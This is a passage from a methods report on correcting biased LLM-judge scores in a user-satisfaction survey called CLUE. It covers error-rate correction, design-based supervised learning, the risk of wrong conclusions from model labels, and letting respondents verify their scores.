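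### When the labelled sample differs from the rest

The difference estimator works only if the labelled answers are typical of the full set. They may not be if a team reuses last year's labels to correct this year's scores. Suppose a categoriser gives a 2 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 3, and scores the rest correctly. If half of last year's answers deserved a 3, the average error was −0.1. If 90% of this year's answers deserve a 3, the average error is −0.18, so last year's correction is too small.

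Lee and colleagues instead correct for error rates, which may stay the same when the share of satisfied users changes. For yes-or-no judgements, let p be the share that the program judges positive, q₁ the share of positive cases it recognises and q₀ the share of negative cases it recognises. The corrected share is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ at 0.9, q₀ at 0.7 and p at 0.6, the corrected share is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. For CLUE's three-point scale, a table of nine percentages replaces the two error rates. It shows, for each deserved score, how often the program assigns each of the three scores. The researchers then solve for the true shares.

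The table needs enough examples of every score. Among 120 answers from mostly satisfied users, only a handful may deserve a 1, which makes the error rates for dissatisfied users very uncertain. Annotators would have to look for more answers that deserve a 1. The method also assumes that the error rates stay the same, so applying one table to every model can fail in the way that Fiedler found.

The correction is worthwhile only if the judge is accurate. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that when half of the cases are positive, a judge that is equally good at recognising positive and negative cases has to be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected results can be more precise than the human labels alone. The requirement gets stricter as the split becomes more uneven. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.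 On an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1 mini did meet it.

### Comparing groups of users

Researchers often need a regression rather than an average. For example, they might ask whether older users are less satisfied after allowing for education. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated this kind of analysis with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

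Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces each program score with an adjusted one. The researchers choose the probability π that a person will label each answer. If a person does label it, the adjusted score is

program's score + (human score − program's score) / π

If nobody labels an answer, the program's score stays as it is. Suppose ten answers deserve a 3, the program gives each of them a 2, and a person labels one of the ten. That answer's adjusted score is 2 + (3 − 2) / 0.1, or 12, and the other nine remain at 2. A 12 is off the three-point scale, but the ten scores average exactly 3 because the labelled answer's correction also accounts for the nine that nobody checked. In the full method, a second model improves the program's scores before this adjustment, using the human labels and other information about each answer.

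The probabilities can differ, as long as the researchers know them and none is zero. For example, a CLUE team could label half of the answers about credibility, which are scarce, and a tenth of the rest.

Egami and colleagues tried the method on real collections of text, labelling 100 documents in each. On a task about misinformation, a model with 78% accuracy got the share of misinformation wrong by nine percentage points on average, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true share. The corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. The method depends on accurate human labels, so careless annotators would replace the model's bias with their own.

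Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often uncorrected labels from language models lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from social science with 18 models, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where human labels didn't, missed one that human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

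Even the best models had about a 31% risk of leading to a wrong conclusion, in a measure that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. These models, which included GPT-4o, were of CLUE's generation, and newer ones probably do better. Greater accuracy lowered the risk but did not eliminate it, and the risk did not correlate with how closely human annotators agreed. CLUE's agreement of 0.94 between annotators therefore does little to protect against wrong conclusions from the program's scores.

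Baumann and colleagues found that results were least reliable near the threshold for significance. CLUE's significant differences in general impression are all at least 3.8 standard errors, well above the threshold of 2.94, which makes a false finding less likely. But Baumann and colleagues also found errors among results far from the threshold.

Researchers can also get false results through their choice of prompt. By picking the right combination of model and prompt, someone could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. For CLUE, rerunning the scores with several reasonable prompts would show whether Claude and Llama come last for general impression with all of them.

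With 100 human labels and no program scores, the false-positive rate was only about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and program labels without a correction. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also brought false positives down to the expected level, but they raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. They produce wider intervals, which make small differences harder to detect. In CLUE, the models are close on most dimensions, so a corrected analysis would probably find fewer differences between them.

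*Beyond Hard Labels* (late 2026) recommends keeping the probabilities that a model gives to each label instead of only its top choice. If a model puts 55% on a 3 and 45% on a 2, the usual method records a 3, but the probabilities give an average of 2.55. This can make the corrected estimates more precise for the same number of human labels.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for computing confidence intervals as labels arrive one at a time. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if researchers keep checking them and stop when they like the result. This method's intervals remain valid, so a team could stop labelling answers once the average is precise enough. The method also uses the program's scores to decide which answers people should check.

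Researchers can apply the standard corrections with free software packages. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists some, including the Python package ppi_py.

### Letting respondents check their scores

Only the respondent knows what they meant by an answer, so human annotators can only judge how it reads to an outsider. In a paper posted in March 2026, Tanaka and Inaba came close to testing whether a model's interpretation matches what respondents meant, using their product-review system. After the interview, participants saw the review and rating that GPT-4 had produced from their answers, and then gave their own rating.

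Outside readers agreed with the predicted ratings much more closely than the participants did, so validating with outside readers alone would have made the predictions look almost perfect. The corrections above have the same limitation, because they replace the program's categorisation of an answer with an annotator's, and both may differ from what the respondent meant.

The reviews may have caused some of the difference, since outsiders saw only these GPT-4 summaries and not the interviews. When the system tailored its questions, 27% of participants said they would need to rewrite more than half of the review before posting it, compared with 38% when it asked a fixed list of questions.

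CLUE could easily add a similar check. At the end of the interview, the software would show participants a short interpretation of each answer, such as "You felt the chatbot partly met your needs", and let them correct it. Participants who had no needs to meet could say so, which would show whether the 15.5% is real. This would also check every interview instead of 120.

The corrections would need to be interpreted carefully, because people may accept a suggested score that is only roughly right, or raise it out of the same leniency that may have inflated the explicit ratings. To measure the first effect, the software could ask a random half of the participants to score their own answers before they see the program's scores. Leniency is harder to remove, so the researchers should keep the original scores and ask for a reason with each change. For example, a participant who changes a 1 to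 a 3 and writes "I was only chatting" has corrected an error, but one who gives no reason may just be lenient.
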